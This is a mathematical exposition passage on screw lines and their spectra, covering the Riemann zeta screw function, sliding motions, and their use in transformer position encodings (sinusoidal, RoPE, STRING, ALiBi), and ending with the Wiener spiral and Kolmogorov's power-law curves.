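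Because the band-limited spectrum has a sharp edge, F oscillates about √2 with shrinking amplitude as t grows. It rises to 1.557 at t = 1.5 and returns to √2 at t = 2. With this kernel, two values that differ by 1.5 are further apart than two that differ by 5. With the other three kernels, the distance always increases with the difference.

### Whole-number parameters

A character count takes only whole-number values, and at whole numbers some frequencies become indistinguishable. If n is an integer, then

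cos((w + 2π)n) = cos(wn) and sin((w + 2π)n) = sin(wn),

because the extra angle is a whole number of turns. A circle with period 10 has frequency 0.628. At the integers it passes through exactly the same points as a circle of the same radius with frequency 6.912, on which the point makes 1.1 turns from each count to the next.

The frequency 2π − w also gives the same distances, because it moves the point by the same angle at each count but in the opposite direction. For w = 0.628, the equivalent frequency is 5.655, which has a period of 1.11. Every frequency therefore has an equivalent between 0 and π, and no count code needs a period shorter than 2. At w = π the vectors alternate between two opposite points, one for even counts and one for odd. At w = 2π the point is in the same place at every count, so the circle adds nothing to the distances.

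When frequencies merge, their squared radii add, but their squared speeds do not. Suppose a curve combines a circle of radius 3 and frequency 0.628 with a circle of radius 4 and frequency 6.912, in perpendicular planes. At the integers, its points lie on a single circle of radius 5 with frequency 0.628. The curve and the single circle agree at every count, but the curve has speed 27.7 and the circle has speed 3.1. One therefore cannot measure the speed between counts from a count code.

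For integer parameters, von Neumann and Schoenberg's formula becomes

F(n)² = gn² + 2 ∫ (1 − cos nw) dμ(w),

where g is the squared speed of the drift and μ gives the combined squared radii at frequencies above 0 and up to π. Conversely, any sequence of vectors whose distances depend only on the difference of the counts has this form, so one can always draw a continuous screw line through it. Even the code with a separate perpendicular direction for every count, which Gurnee and colleagues consider wasteful, lies on such a curve. The band-limited kernel in the table is zero at every integer except 0, so its curve passes through mutually perpendicular vectors at the counts. Its spectrum gives equal weight to all frequencies up to π.

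Sampling more coarsely merges more frequencies. If an experiment uses only the numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on, frequencies that differ by 2π/10 become indistinguishable, and a circle with period 10 can't be detected because every sample lands on the same point.

### A screw line made from the primes

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. It is zero at infinitely many points whose real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is that all these zeros have real part ½, so each is ½ + iy for some real height y. The first heights above the real axis are about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01, and each zero above the axis has a mirror image below it.

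Suzuki (2022), in *Aspects of the Screw Function Corresponding to the Riemann Zeta-Function*, defined a function Ψ(t) from the prime numbers. For t ≥ 0 it is

Ψ(t) = 4(e^{t/2} + e^{−t/2} − 2) − Σ Λ(n)(t − log n)/√n + two smooth terms without primes,

and for negative t it takes the same value as at −t. The sum runs over all whole numbers n up to e^t, and Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. At t = 1 only n = 2 contributes, because e ≈ 2.718. The first term is then 1.021, the prime term is −0.150, and the smooth terms are −2.686 and 1.859. They add up to 0.044.

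Suzuki proved that √(2Ψ(t)) is a screw function if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The connection is a second formula for the same function,

Ψ(t) = Σ (1 − cos yt)/y²,

where the sum runs over all the zeros, written as ½ + iy. If every y is real, each term is half the squared chord of a circle, and the sum is half the squared distance on a screw line. If a zero lay off the line, its y would have an imaginary part b, and cos yt would grow exponentially, like e^{|b|t}. By the triangle inequality, F(nt) is at most nF(t), so no squared distance can grow faster than t². Suzuki showed that Ψ is in fact bounded exactly when the hypothesis holds, and that it is never negative exactly when the hypothesis holds. A single t with Ψ(t) < 0 would have been enough to refute it.

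On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the compilation of all 175,187 modules and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The June 2026 version of Suzuki's survey of screw functions predates the proof and describes the hypothesis as open.

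The screw line therefore exists, and its frequencies are the heights of the zeta zeros. A zero at height y and its partner at −y give a circle of frequency y and radius √2/y. The speed around every circle is √2, so γ jumps by 2 at half of each height. There are infinitely many circles, so the total weight and the speed of the curve are both infinite. But the squared radii have a finite sum, and the whole curve lies on a sphere of radius about 0.215. The largest circle has radius 0.100 and frequency 14.13, and accounts for about 22 per cent of the sphere's squared radius. At t = 1 the curve is √0.088 ≈ 0.297 from its starting point.

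Constructing the screw line from its spectrum requires knowing the zeros of the zeta function in advance. Suzuki's *The Screw Line of the Riemann Zeta-Function and Its Applications* (2022) gives a construction that doesn't, in which each x(t) is an explicit function built from the primes, the zeta function and the gamma function. The proof that these functions form the right screw line relied on the Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem. The same is true of the proof in Suzuki's *On the Hilbert Space Derived from the Weil Distribution* (2023) that the heights of the zeros are the eigenvalues of a self-adjoint operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a symmetric matrix.

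## The rigid motion that slides the curve along itself, and its use in position encodings

Turn a helix about its axis, push it along the axis by the matching amount, and it lies exactly on top of itself again. In 1940 Kolmogorov characterised screw lines by this property. For every shift u there is a rigid motion, the sliding motion, that carries each point x(t) to x(t + u):

x(t + u) = U_u x(t) + b_u for all t.

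Here U_u is a linear map that preserves lengths, b_u is a vector, and neither depends on t. For the helix (cos t, sin t, t), U_u rotates the first two coordinates by the angle u, and b_u = (0, 0, u).

A network that stores a count on such a curve can therefore use the same matrix to add 5 to any count. Some hand-designed position encodings for transformers rely on the same property.

### Why the motion exists

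For fixed u, the shifted curve x(t + u) has the same F as x(t), and two curves with the same F differ only by a rigid motion. To write this motion down, we temporarily place the origin at x(0). The motion's linear part, U_u, sends each chord x(t) − x(s) to the shifted chord x(t + u) − x(s + u), and each linear combination of chords to the same combination of shifted chords.

This map preserves lengths because the inner products of chords depend only on F. It extends to limits of combinations, and so to the whole space that the curve spans. Its inverse is U_{−u}. Taking s = 0 gives x(t + u) = U_u x(t) + x(u), so b_u = x(u) for this choice of origin.

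Sliding by v and then by u is the same as sliding by u + v, so U_{u+v} = U_u U_v. The order of the two slides makes no difference, and comparing their shifts gives

(I − U_u) b_v = (I − U_v) b_u,

where I is the identity. Because of this equation, all the rotations in a plane turn out to have the same centre.

The curve determines the motion only on the space it spans. A count code may span a few of the residual stream's several thousand dimensions, so the distances between its points don't determine how a matrix that advances the count acts on the remaining dimensions.

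If the inner products of the points themselves are invariant, the shift b_u is zero. Kolmogorov (1941), in *Stationary Sequences in Hilbert Space*, calls such a sequence of vectors stationary. A single map U then generates the whole sequence, since x(n) = Uⁿ x(0).

### What Stone's theorem adds

As u varies, U_u moves each chord continuously, because the curve is continuous. The same is then true of every vector in the space. Such families are the subject of Marshall Stone's theorem, from *On one-parameter unitary groups in Hilbert space* (1932). In a complex Hilbert space, they all have the form

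U_u = exp(iuH),

where H is self-adjoint. The spectrum of H consists of real numbers w, and on the part of the space that belongs to w, U_u multiplies by e^{iwu}, which is a rotation by the angle wu. The linear part of every sliding motion therefore consists of rotations at fixed frequencies, possibly a continuous range of them. This is a second route to the frequencies in von Neumann and Schoenberg's formula.

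For the helix, Suzuki finds that the operator acts on a three-dimensional space and has eigenvalues 0, 1 and −1. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the climb, and ±1 correspond to the rotation.

Stone's theorem describes U_u but not the shift b_u, which can behave differently in infinitely many dimensions. In finitely many dimensions, a curve with no straight direction always has a centre, a point that all its sliding motions leave fixed. The curve that combines ever larger and slower circles, and gets about 12.5 from its start by t = 100, has no straight direction and no centre. Every point of the curve would be equally far from a centre, which is impossible because the curve is unbounded.

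### The form of the curve in finitely many dimensions

If the curve spans finitely many dimensions, U_u is a matrix and ordinary algebra is enough. Von Neumann showed in 1927 that a continuous family of matrices with U_{u+v} = U_u U_v is automatically differentiable. Let A be its derivative at u = 0. Then the derivative at any u is AU_u, and the solution is

U_u = exp(uA) = I + uA + u²A²/2 + …

Since U_u preserves lengths, U_uᵀU_u = I. Differentiating at u = 0 gives Aᵀ + A = 0, so A is antisymmetric.

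It follows that Av is perpendicular to v for every vector v, and that A² is symmetric. The eigenvalues of A² are zero or negative, so we can write them as −w². Take a unit vector v with A²v = −w²v and w > 0. Then v′ = Av/w is a unit vector perpendicular to v, with Av = wv′ and Av′ = −wv. So exp(uA) rotates the plane of v and v′ by the angle wu. A also maps the space perpendicular to this plane into itself, so we can split off another plane, and continue until A is zero on whatever is left.

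Tingley next finds the shift vectors b_s. In a plane with frequency w, Tingley picks a slide s for which U_s is not the identity. The equation (I − U_s)c = b_s then has exactly one solution c, which is a fixed point of the motion. By the equation for two slides, b_u = (I − U_u)c for every other slide u, so c is the centre of all the rotations in the plane. Where A is zero, U_u is the identity, so b_{u+v} = b_u + b_v. Since b_u is also continuous in u, it is u times a fixed vector, and the motion is in a straight line at constant speed.

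With suitable perpendicular axes and the origin at the centre, every screw line in finitely many dimensions is therefore

x(t) = (R₁ cos w₁t, R₁ sin w₁t, …, R_m cos w_m t, R_m sin w_m t, vt),

where the last coordinate is missing if there is no drift. The frequencies are all different, because circles with the same frequency merge into one.

### A code for counts in five dimensions

Suppose a network represents the count n by

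x(n) = (3 cos(2πn/10), 3 sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/4), sin(2πn/4), n/5).

This is a circle of radius 3 with period 10, a circle of radius 1 with period 4, and a slow climb. To add 5, turn the large circle by half a turn, turn the small one by one and a quarter turns, which is the same as a quarter turn, and raise the last coordinate by 1:

(a, b, c, d, e) → (−a, −b, −d, c, e + 1).

Applying this rule to x(0) = (3, 0, 1, 0, 0) gives x(5) = (−3, 0, 0, 1, 1), and applying it again gives x(10) = (3, 0, −1, 0, 2). The same rule takes x(73) to x(78).

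The squared distance between counts 5 apart is 36 + 2 + 1 = 39, and between counts 10 apart it is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. So counts 10 apart are closer together (distance 2.83) than counts 5 apart (distance 6.24).

The eigenvalues of A² are −0.395 (twice), −2.467 (twice) and 0. The square roots of 0.395 and 2.467 are 0.628 and 1.571, the frequencies for periods 10 and 4. Rotating the axes would change the entries of A but not these eigenvalues, so the frequencies can be recovered even if the code is not aligned with the network's coordinate axes.

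We can recover the centre in the same way. If the large circle were centred at (4, 0), adding 5 would send (a, b) to (−a + 8, −b). Since U₅ = −I in this plane, the equation (I − U₅)c = (8, 0) becomes 2c = (8, 0), so c = (4, 0). We could not find the centre by adding 10, because that leaves every point of this circle where it is.

### One matrix for every value

A transformer does much of its processing by multiplying vectors by fixed matrices. On a screw line, multiplying by one such matrix and adding one constant vector increases every encoded value by a given amount. Most curves don't allow this. For example, on the curve (t, |t|), the point at t = −1 is the midpoint of the points at t = −2 and t = 0. Adding 1 to each value of t would move the middle point to (0, 0) and the outer two to (−1, 1) and (1, 1), whose midpoint is (0, 1). Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector preserves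 midpoints, so no choice of matrix and vector can add 1 to every value encoded on this curve.

Other curves also have this property. On the parabola (t, t²), the map (a, b) → (a + 1, b + 2a + 1) adds 1 to t. But this map stretches the space, so an error of 0.1 in the first coordinate causes an error of 2 in the second after ten steps. On a screw line the map is a rigid motion, so an error stays the same size however many times the network applies the map.

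The property means little when the vectors for all the values are linearly independent, because some matrix will then send them to any chosen set of vectors. It is informative only when there are clearly more values than dimensions.

Attention can use the same map to compare positions. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the inner product of one token's query with another's key is a score that determines how much the first token draws on the second. Several attention heads compute such scores in parallel. For a bounded code centred at the origin, the inner product of U_u x(s) with x(t) depends only on t − s − u and is largest when t = s + u. A head can therefore use U_{−1} to find the previous token from any position. Attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku shift the character-count curve in a similar way.

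### The sinusoidal encoding of 2017

Without information about position, attention would treat a sentence as an unordered set of tokens. In the first transformer, Vaswani and colleagues solved this in 2017 by adding a fixed vector to each token's vector according to its position t. With 512 dimensions, this vector consists of 256 pairs

(sin w_k t, cos w_k t), with w_k = 10,000^(−k/256) and k = 0, 1, …, 255.

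Each pair of coordinates traces a unit circle, so the whole code is a screw line with 256 frequencies and no drift. The periods run from 6.28 tokens to about 60,600. The frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with 64 per factor of ten, and span almost four factors of ten.

The squared distance between two positions t apart is

F(t)² = Σ 2(1 − cos w_k t).

If w_k t is much less than 1, the circle has hardly turned and contributes almost nothing. If w_k t is much greater than 1, the contribution is anywhere between 0 and 4, with an average of 2. The boundary is around w_k = 1/t, and about 64 log₁₀ t of the frequencies lie above it. The sum is therefore roughly 128 log₁₀ t plus a constant. To find the constant, replace the sum by an integral:

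F(t)² ≈ (128/ln 10) ∫₀ᵗ (1 − cos v)/v dv.

For large t the integral is close to ln t + 0.577, and the constant 0.577 contributes 32 to F(t)². The integral underestimates the sum it replaces by about 1 on average, so F(t)² ≈ 128 log₁₀ t + 33.

| Positions apart, t | F(t)² from the sum | 128 log₁₀ t + 33 | Distance F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 33 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 164 | 161 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 288 | 289 | 17.0 |
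| 1,000 | 422 | 417 | 20.5 |

The approximation fails at t = 1, because even the fastest circle has turned by only one radian. It fails again beyond about 10,000, where nearly all the circles contribute and F(t)² fluctuates around 512. Between these limits, the distance grows slowly, like the square root of a logarithm. Two tokens 1,000 apart are only 1.6 times as far apart in the code as two tokens 10 apart. This compression depends only on the gap between two positions, so positions 5 and 15 are exactly as far apart in the code as positions 1,005 and 1,015.

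Attention scores do not automatically have this invariance. The part of a score that depends only on the two positions is x(s)ᵀWx(t), where W is a learned matrix. It depends only on t − s if U_uᵀWU_u = W for every shift u. Such a W can rotate and rescale each of the 256 planes but cannot mix them, which leaves 512 free parameters out of 262,144. Nothing in the design forces training to produce such a matrix. The scores also contain terms that combine one token's position with the other token's content.

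### Rotary encoding

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many large language models use, avoids this problem by applying the rotations after the learned matrices. It adds no position vector. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates the n-th pair by the token's position times θ_n (Schenck, Reid and colleagues, 2025, *Learning the RoPEs*). For vectors with d coordinates, the original frequencies are θ_n = 10,000^(−2(n−1)/d), which have the same logarithmic spacing as those in the sinusoidal encoding.

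These rotations are the maps U_u of a screw line without drift. The score between a query q at position i and a key k at position j becomes

(U_i q)ᵀ(U_j k) = qᵀU_{j−i} k,

which depends on the positions only through j − i. Take a single pair with θ = 0.1 and q = k = (1, 0). At positions 7 and 10 the two vectors have turned by 0.7 and 1.0 radians, so the score is cos 0.3 = 0.955. At positions 107 and 110 it is the same.

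If we hold the query's content fixed and vary its position i, U_i q traces a screw line. The encoding's design sets the line's frequencies. The radius of each circle is the length of the corresponding pair of coordinates in q, so the radii depend on the content. If nearly all of q's length is in the slowly rotating pairs, small changes of position barely change U_i q.

Later designs often change the frequencies. One variant raises the base from 10,000 to 500,000, which for d = 128 lengthens the slowest period from about 54,000 tokens to about 2.6 million. Another sets the lowest frequencies to zero, so that some pairs don't rotate and their contribution to the attention score depends on content but not on distance.

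RoPE acts only on queries and keys and puts no position vector into the residual stream. If a model with RoPE has a code for position or character count in its residual stream, training produced that code, and RoPE's invariance does not guarantee that the code is a screw line.

### Which encodings translation invariance allows

Schenck and colleagues proved that rotations are the only possibility under certain assumptions. Suppose that an encoding multiplies both queries and keys by a square matrix R(r) that depends on the position r, and that

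- R(r)ᵀR(s) = R(s − r) for all positions r and s,
- R(0) = I, and
- R is continuously differentiable.

Then R(r) = exp(rL) with L antisymmetric, by the same argument as for U_u. Setting r = s shows that R(r) preserves lengths, and setting s = 0 gives R(r)ᵀ = R(−r). Hence R(r + s) = R(r)R(s), and differentiating yields the exponential. Schenck and colleagues instead write each rotation as an exponential and infer that the generators commute because the rotations do. That inference fails for some choices of generator. For example, full turns about different axes are all the identity, so they commute, but their generators do not. The argument by differentiation avoids this problem because it does not require choosing a generator for each rotation.

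Positions with several coordinates, such as those of image patches, need one antisymmetric matrix per coordinate, and these matrices must commute. They then share the same planes, and the rotation angle in each plane is a weighted sum of the coordinates. *Fuglede's conjecture, differential operators and unitary groups of local translations* (2024) uses the version of Stone's theorem for several coordinates to derive frequencies from a group of shifts. LieRE, an earlier encoding, learns a matrix for each coordinate without requiring them to commute, and Schenck and colleagues point out that this breaks the invariance.

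By the normal form, every encoding in the theorem is RoPE in rotated axes, with some choice of frequencies. Schenck and colleagues call this larger family STRING. The learned matrices that produce queries and keys can absorb a change of axes, so in ordinary attention RoPE with free frequencies can represent everything that STRING can. STRING still did better in Schenck and colleagues' tests. On the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, two versions of it reached 81.1 and 81.2 per cent accuracy, against 80.2 for RoPE. They suggest that learning the axes explicitly makes training more effective.

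They call the first assumption sufficient but not necessary for invariance, but it is necessary given the other assumptions. If R(r)ᵀR(s) depends only on s − r, setting r = 0 and using R(0) = I shows that this product equals R(s − r). Dropping the assumption R(0) = I changes little. The map that carries R(r)q to R(r + u)q for every q and r preserves inner products, so R(r) is still a rotation applied after the fixed map R(0).

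The restriction to rotations depends on queries and keys getting the same matrix. Suppose instead that queries get G(i) and keys get H(j), with G(0) = H(0) = I and G(i)ᵀH(j) = M(j − i). Setting i = 0 gives H(j) = M(j), and setting j = 0 gives G(i)ᵀ = M(−i). Hence M(j − i) = M(−i)M(j), and if M is continuous, M(m) = exp(mN), where N can be any square matrix. The scores can therefore contain exponential growth or decay and powers of the offset, as well as rotations.

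Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Representational Position Encoding*, show that one such encoding is ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases". It adds β(j − i) to each score, a penalty proportional to how far back the key lies. To write this as a matrix product, extend the query to (q, 1, 0) and the key to (k, 0, 1), and let N have a single non-zero entry β that links the two new coordinates. Since N² = 0, exp(mN) is just I + mN. The vectors become

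(q, 1, −βi) and (k, βj, 1),

and their inner product is q·k + β(j − i). As the positions vary, the queries and keys move along two different straight lines. If they shared a line, as a single matrix for both would require, their inner product would contain ij and would not be invariant.

Zhang and colleagues' framework, GRAPE, includes both the rotations and these additive terms. They also consider rotations in overlapping planes, but these add no new frequency patterns, because the sum of their generators is still an antisymmetric matrix, which again generates rotations in perpendicular planes.

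Zhang and colleagues trained language models with different position encodings on 50 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. With 353 million parameters, the averages were 51.7 per cent for RoPE, 51.8 for rotations in learned planes and 52.9 for ALiBi. With 770 million parameters, they were 55.8, 54.8 and 56.4. The best encoding in both comparisons scored 53.3 and 56.9. It adds a penalty that depends on the tokens' content as well as their distance, so it is not exactly translation invariant.

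## The Wiener spiral and other power-law curves

The position encodings above have finitely many frequencies and trace smooth curves. The Wiener spiral contains every frequency, has no tangent at any point, and has infinite length between any two of its points. It is still easy to build, and one simple way of counting leads to it.

### Counting with a new direction at every step

Suppose a network counts by adding a unit vector at every step, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If these vectors are e₁, e₂, …, the code for the count n is

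x(n) = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n.

The chord from count m to a later count n is a sum of n − m perpendicular unit vectors. By Pythagoras its squared length is n − m, so F(n) = √n.

The table compares 150 such steps with a straight line and a circle. In all three codes, the points for neighbouring counts are a distance of 1 apart. The circle closes after 151 steps, so each count from 0 to 150 has its own point.

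| Difference of counts | New direction each step | Straight line | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 23.9 |
| 75 | 8.7 | 75 | 48.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 42.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 150 | 1 |
| Dimensions used | 150 | 1 | 2 |

The first code separates neighbours as well as the line does, yet its two most distant points are only 12.2 apart. The circle is also more compact than the line, but it puts counts 0 and 150 next to each other. The first code's compactness requires many dimensions, about as many as a code with a separate perpendicular direction for every count. In that code all counts are equally far apart, whereas in the first code the distance still grows with the difference between counts. The first code also makes it easy to check whether the count has reached 100, because the coordinate along e₁₀₀ is 0 before that and 1 from then on.

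The 151 points are corners of a 150-dimensional cube, and the count moves along its edges from one corner to the opposite one. All the points are therefore √150/2 ≈ 6.1 from the cube's centre. Relative to the centre, x(n) has n coordinates equal to ½ and the rest equal to −½, and the inner product of x(m) and x(n) is 37.5 − ½|n − m|. This finite stretch of a screw line therefore has an origin from which inner products depend only on |n − m|, which an unbounded screw line does not have.

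Subtracting the average vector would not reveal this, because the average is not the cube's centre. Counts 0 and 75 are both at squared distance 37.5 from the centre, but their squared distances from the average are 49.8 and 12.6.

### From steps to a curve

To get a continuous curve, we take more, shorter steps. With n steps of length 1/√n between t = 0 and t = 1, the squared distance from start to end is 1 for every n. In the limit, each x(t) is a function instead of a list of coordinates. For t ≥ 0, let x(t) be the function that equals 1 on [0, t] and 0 elsewhere. For t < 0, let it equal −1 on [t, 0] and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of two functions is again the integral of their product.

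If s < t, the chord x(t) − x(s) is the function that equals 1 between s and t and 0 elsewhere. Its squared length is t − s, so

F(t) = √|t|.

This is the Wiener spiral, which *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (Kabluchko and Marynych, 2022) credits to Kolmogorov. It is continuous because the distance √|t − s| goes to 0 as s approaches t. Chords over non-overlapping intervals are perpendicular because wherever one function is 1 the other is 0, so the integral of their product is zero.

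Any three points of the curve form a right-angled triangle, as Kahane (2007) notes in *A Brownian quasi-helix in IR4, built from an automatic sequence*. This follows from the distances alone. If r < s < t, the squared distances s − r and t − s add up to t − r, the squared distance between x(r) and x(t), so by the converse of Pythagoras's theorem the triangle has a right angle at x(s). For example, the points at 0, 1 and 4 form a triangle with sides 1, √3 and 2.

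The sliding motion takes x(t) to x(t + u) by shifting the function to the right by u and adding x(u), which fills the gap left by the shift.

The spectrum follows from the integral

∫₀^∞ sin²(tu)/u² du = π|t|/2.

Von Neumann and Schoenberg's formula gives γ the constant density 2/π, so frequency bands of equal width contribute equally to the squared speed. The total squared speed is infinite. Because γ has no jump at zero, the curve has no drift, although it moves arbitrarily far from its start.

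### No tangent and no finite length

On the Wiener spiral, a chord over a parameter interval of length h has length √h. The ratio of chord length to h is 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so the curve has no velocity at any point.

The Wiener spiral also has no tangent at any point. The chords from x(t) to x(t + h) and to x(t + h/4) have lengths √h and √(h/4), and their inner product is h/4. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore (h/4)/(√h·√(h/4)) = ½, so the angle is 60° however small h is. If the curve had a tangent at x(t), the angle would shrink to zero as h did.

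If we divide the curve between t = 0 and t = 1 into n pieces at equal intervals of t, the chords each have length 1/√n and add up to √n, which is 10 for a hundred pieces and 1,000 for a million. Over any interval of length T, the chords add up to √(nT), which grows without limit as n increases, so every section of the curve is infinitely long. The squared lengths of the chords, however, add up to T for every n.

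The curve has Hausdorff dimension 2, as a surface does. To find this dimension, one covers the curve with small sets and adds up the q-th powers of their diameters. The dimension is the value of q at which the smallest possible sum changes from infinite to zero as the sets shrink. The n equal pieces each have diameter n^(−1/2), so their sum is n·n^(−q/2). This tends to zero if q is above 2, so the dimension is at most 2. Ravishankar and Salas (1990), in *On the Existence of Locally Heavy Arcs*, showed that no other covering lowers this bound. The parameters of the points in a set of diameter d all lie within an interval of length d², so the squared diameters must add up to at least 1.

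They also proved that any projection of the curve onto finitely many dimensions has dimension 1, unless it is a single point. The coordinate of x(t) along a fixed function g is the integral of g from 0 to t, so it travels a total distance of at most ∫|g| between t = 0 and t = 1. The projected curve therefore has finite length, and a plot of two or three principal components would not show that the full curve has infinite length.

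### Crinkled arcs

A crinkled arc is a continuous curve whose chords over non-overlapping intervals are perpendicular. The mathematician Paul Halmos asked readers to construct one in *A Hilbert Space Problem Book* (1967). He observed that the curve must make a right-angle turn between the far ends of two such chords, so it seems to turn sharply at every point. According to *Crinkled Arcs And Brownian Motion* (Wood, 2025), Halmos also claimed that everyone who solves the problem finds the same curve, whose point at t is the function equal to 1 on [0, t] and 0 elsewhere.

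Johnson (1970), in *A crinkled arc*, proved that there is essentially no other. One can see why by measuring how far a crinkled arc f has moved from its start. Let φ(t) = ‖f(t) − f(0)‖². The chord from f(0) to f(s) is perpendicular to the chord from f(s) to f(t), so by Pythagoras

‖f(t) − f(s)‖² = φ(t) − φ(s) for s < t.

So φ never decreases. If we use φ as the parameter instead of t, the squared distance between two points equals the difference between their parameters, although the definition of a crinkled arc does not require distances to depend only on a difference. Two curves with the same distances differ only by a rigid motion.

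Vitale (1975), in *Representation of a crinkled arc*, used Johnson's result to write every crinkled arc, suitably normalised, as

f(t) = √2 Σ x_n sin((n − ½)πt)/((n − ½)π), for t between 0 and 1,

where n runs over 1, 2, 3, … and the x_n are perpendicular unit vectors. Wood derives these coordinates by expanding the functions x(t) in cosines. A different set of cosines gives the coordinates t and √2 sin(nπt)/(nπ) for the same curve. The frequencies in the first version are π/2, 3π/2, 5π/2 and so on, while the second has a straight-line term and the frequencies π, 2π, 3π and so on.

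The curve's spectrum is continuous and has no drift, so neither list is that spectrum. Each sine in the lists lacks the matching cosine that would make it a circle. Clean sine waves in the coordinates of a code are therefore not enough to determine which frequencies its screw line contains.

### Random variables as vectors

Random variables with mean zero and finite variance also form a Hilbert space. The inner product of X and Y is the mean of XY, which is their covariance. The length of X is its standard deviation, and two variables are perpendicular when they are uncorrelated.

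Brownian motion is the jitter of a small particle, such as a pollen grain in water. In Norbert Wiener's mathematical model, B_t is the particle's position along one axis at time t, and B₀ = 0. Changes in position over non-overlapping intervals are independent. The change from time s to a later time t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t − s. The squared distance between B_s and B_t is therefore |t − s|, and the variables B_t trace a Wiener spiral.

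The inner product of x(s) and x(t) is the covariance of B_s and B_t, which is the smaller of s and t. When s ≤ t, the cosine of the angle between them is √(s/t). Scaling all the vectors to unit length would therefore make their distances depend on the ratio of the parameters instead of the difference.

The spiral consists of the random variables themselves, so it is fixed, unlike the path of a particle, which is one random outcome. Its shape depends only on the covariances of these variables, so different processes can trace the same spiral. For example, let N_t count events that occur independently at an average rate of one per unit of time. The changes in N_t − t over non-overlapping intervals are uncorrelated, and the change from time s to a later time t has variance t − s. This process therefore traces the same spiral as Brownian motion, although its paths jump and Brownian paths do not.

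Over a short time h, a Brownian path changes by roughly √h, so its critical exponent in time is ½. *Regularity of Gaussian processes, metric entropy and the Wills functional* (2026) relates this exponent to the spiral's geometry. If one measures the gap between two times by the distance between their points on the spiral, the exponent is 1. Gaussian processes indexed in this way by compact sets in finitely many dimensions have the same exponent.

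In many dimensions, a single random path comes close to the Wiener spiral. If the path's coordinates are d independent Brownian motions, each divided by √d, the squared distance between its positions at times s and t is the average of d independent squared changes, each with mean |t − s|. For large d, this average is close to |t − s|. Kabluchko and Marynych proved that the path converges to the Wiener spiral. They proved the same for random walks, with distances divided by the square root of the number of steps, as the number of steps and the number of dimensions both grow. The steps must have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates, and no coordinate may dominate.

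Independent random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a network that counted by adding new directions would not need to make them exactly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the inner product of two random unit vectors has mean zero and standard deviation 1/64. After 150 random unit steps, the squared distance from the start has mean 150 and standard deviation 3.3. The distance is about 12.2, with a typical deviation of 0.13.

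### Kolmogorov's power laws

The Wiener spiral belongs to a family of screw lines that Kolmogorov studied in 1940, with

F(t) = |t|^H for 0 < H < 1.

Shiryaev (1999), in *Kolmogorov and the Turbulence*, calls the whole family Wiener spirals, but here the name refers only to H = ½. Schoenberg's criterion allows all these powers, and the classification gives their spectra. If γ has the density u^(1−2H), substituting v = tu gives, for t > 0,

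∫₀^∞ sin²(tu) u^(−1−2H) du = t^(2H) ∫₀^∞ sin²(v) v^(−1−2H) dv.

The integral on the right is a constant. Near v = 0 the integrand behaves like v^(1−2H), so the integral is finite there only if H < 1. For large v it is finite only if H > 0. The spectral density is therefore u^(1−2H), up to a constant factor, for every H between 0 and 1. It is flat for H = ½, decreases with frequency if H is larger and increases with frequency if H is smaller.

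These are densities of squared speed. For squared radii the exponent is −1 − 2H, and authors use both conventions.

We can also write the curves down explicitly. Mandelbrot and Van Ness (1968), in *Fractional Brownian Motions, Fractional Noises and Applications*, used a weighting of the past that corresponds to the functions

x(t)(y) = (t − y)₊^(H−½) − (−y)₊^(H−½),

where the subscript plus means that a term is zero unless its bracket is positive. In the chord x(t) − x(s) the second term cancels. Adding u to both parameters then only shifts the chord to the right by u, which leaves its length unchanged. Stretching t and y by a factor a multiplies the function by a^(H−½) and its length by a further √a, or a^H in all. For H = ½ both powers are constant, and x(t) is again the function equal to 1 between 0 and t.

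Like the Wiener spiral, all these curves have no velocity and infinite length. The chord length h^H divided by h is h^(H−1), which grows without limit as h shrinks. If we split the curve between t = 0 and t = 1 into n pieces of equal duration, their total chord length is n^(1−H), which grows without limit as n increases. The Hausdorff dimension is 1/H, by the same covering argument as for the spiral.

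### The angle between successive chords

Let a be the chord from x(0) to x(1) and b the chord from x(1) to x(2). Both have length 1, and a + b has length 2^H, so

2^(2H) = ‖a + b‖² = 2 + 2⟨a, b⟩, and ⟨a, b⟩ = 2^(2H−1) − 1.

This is the cosine of the angle between them. In terms of random variables, it is the correlation between two successive changes. At 0° the curve would continue in a straight line.

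| H | Exponent 1 − 2H of the spectral density | Correlation of adjacent chords | Angle | F(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.426 | 115° | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.293 | 107° | 3.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.206 | 102° | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 90° | 10 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.414 | 66° | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.741 | 42° | 63.1 |

As H approaches 1, the angle tends to 0° and the curve approaches a straight line. As H approaches 0, the angle tends to 120°, because any three points approach the corners of an equilateral triangle.

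When H is below ½, each chord partly reverses the one before, so the distance grows more slowly than on the Wiener spiral. When H is above ½, each chord partly continues the one before. If H = 0.75 and we know only how much the process changed over the last interval, the best linear forecast of its change over the next interval of the same length is 0.414 times the last change. If H = ½, the best forecast is no change.

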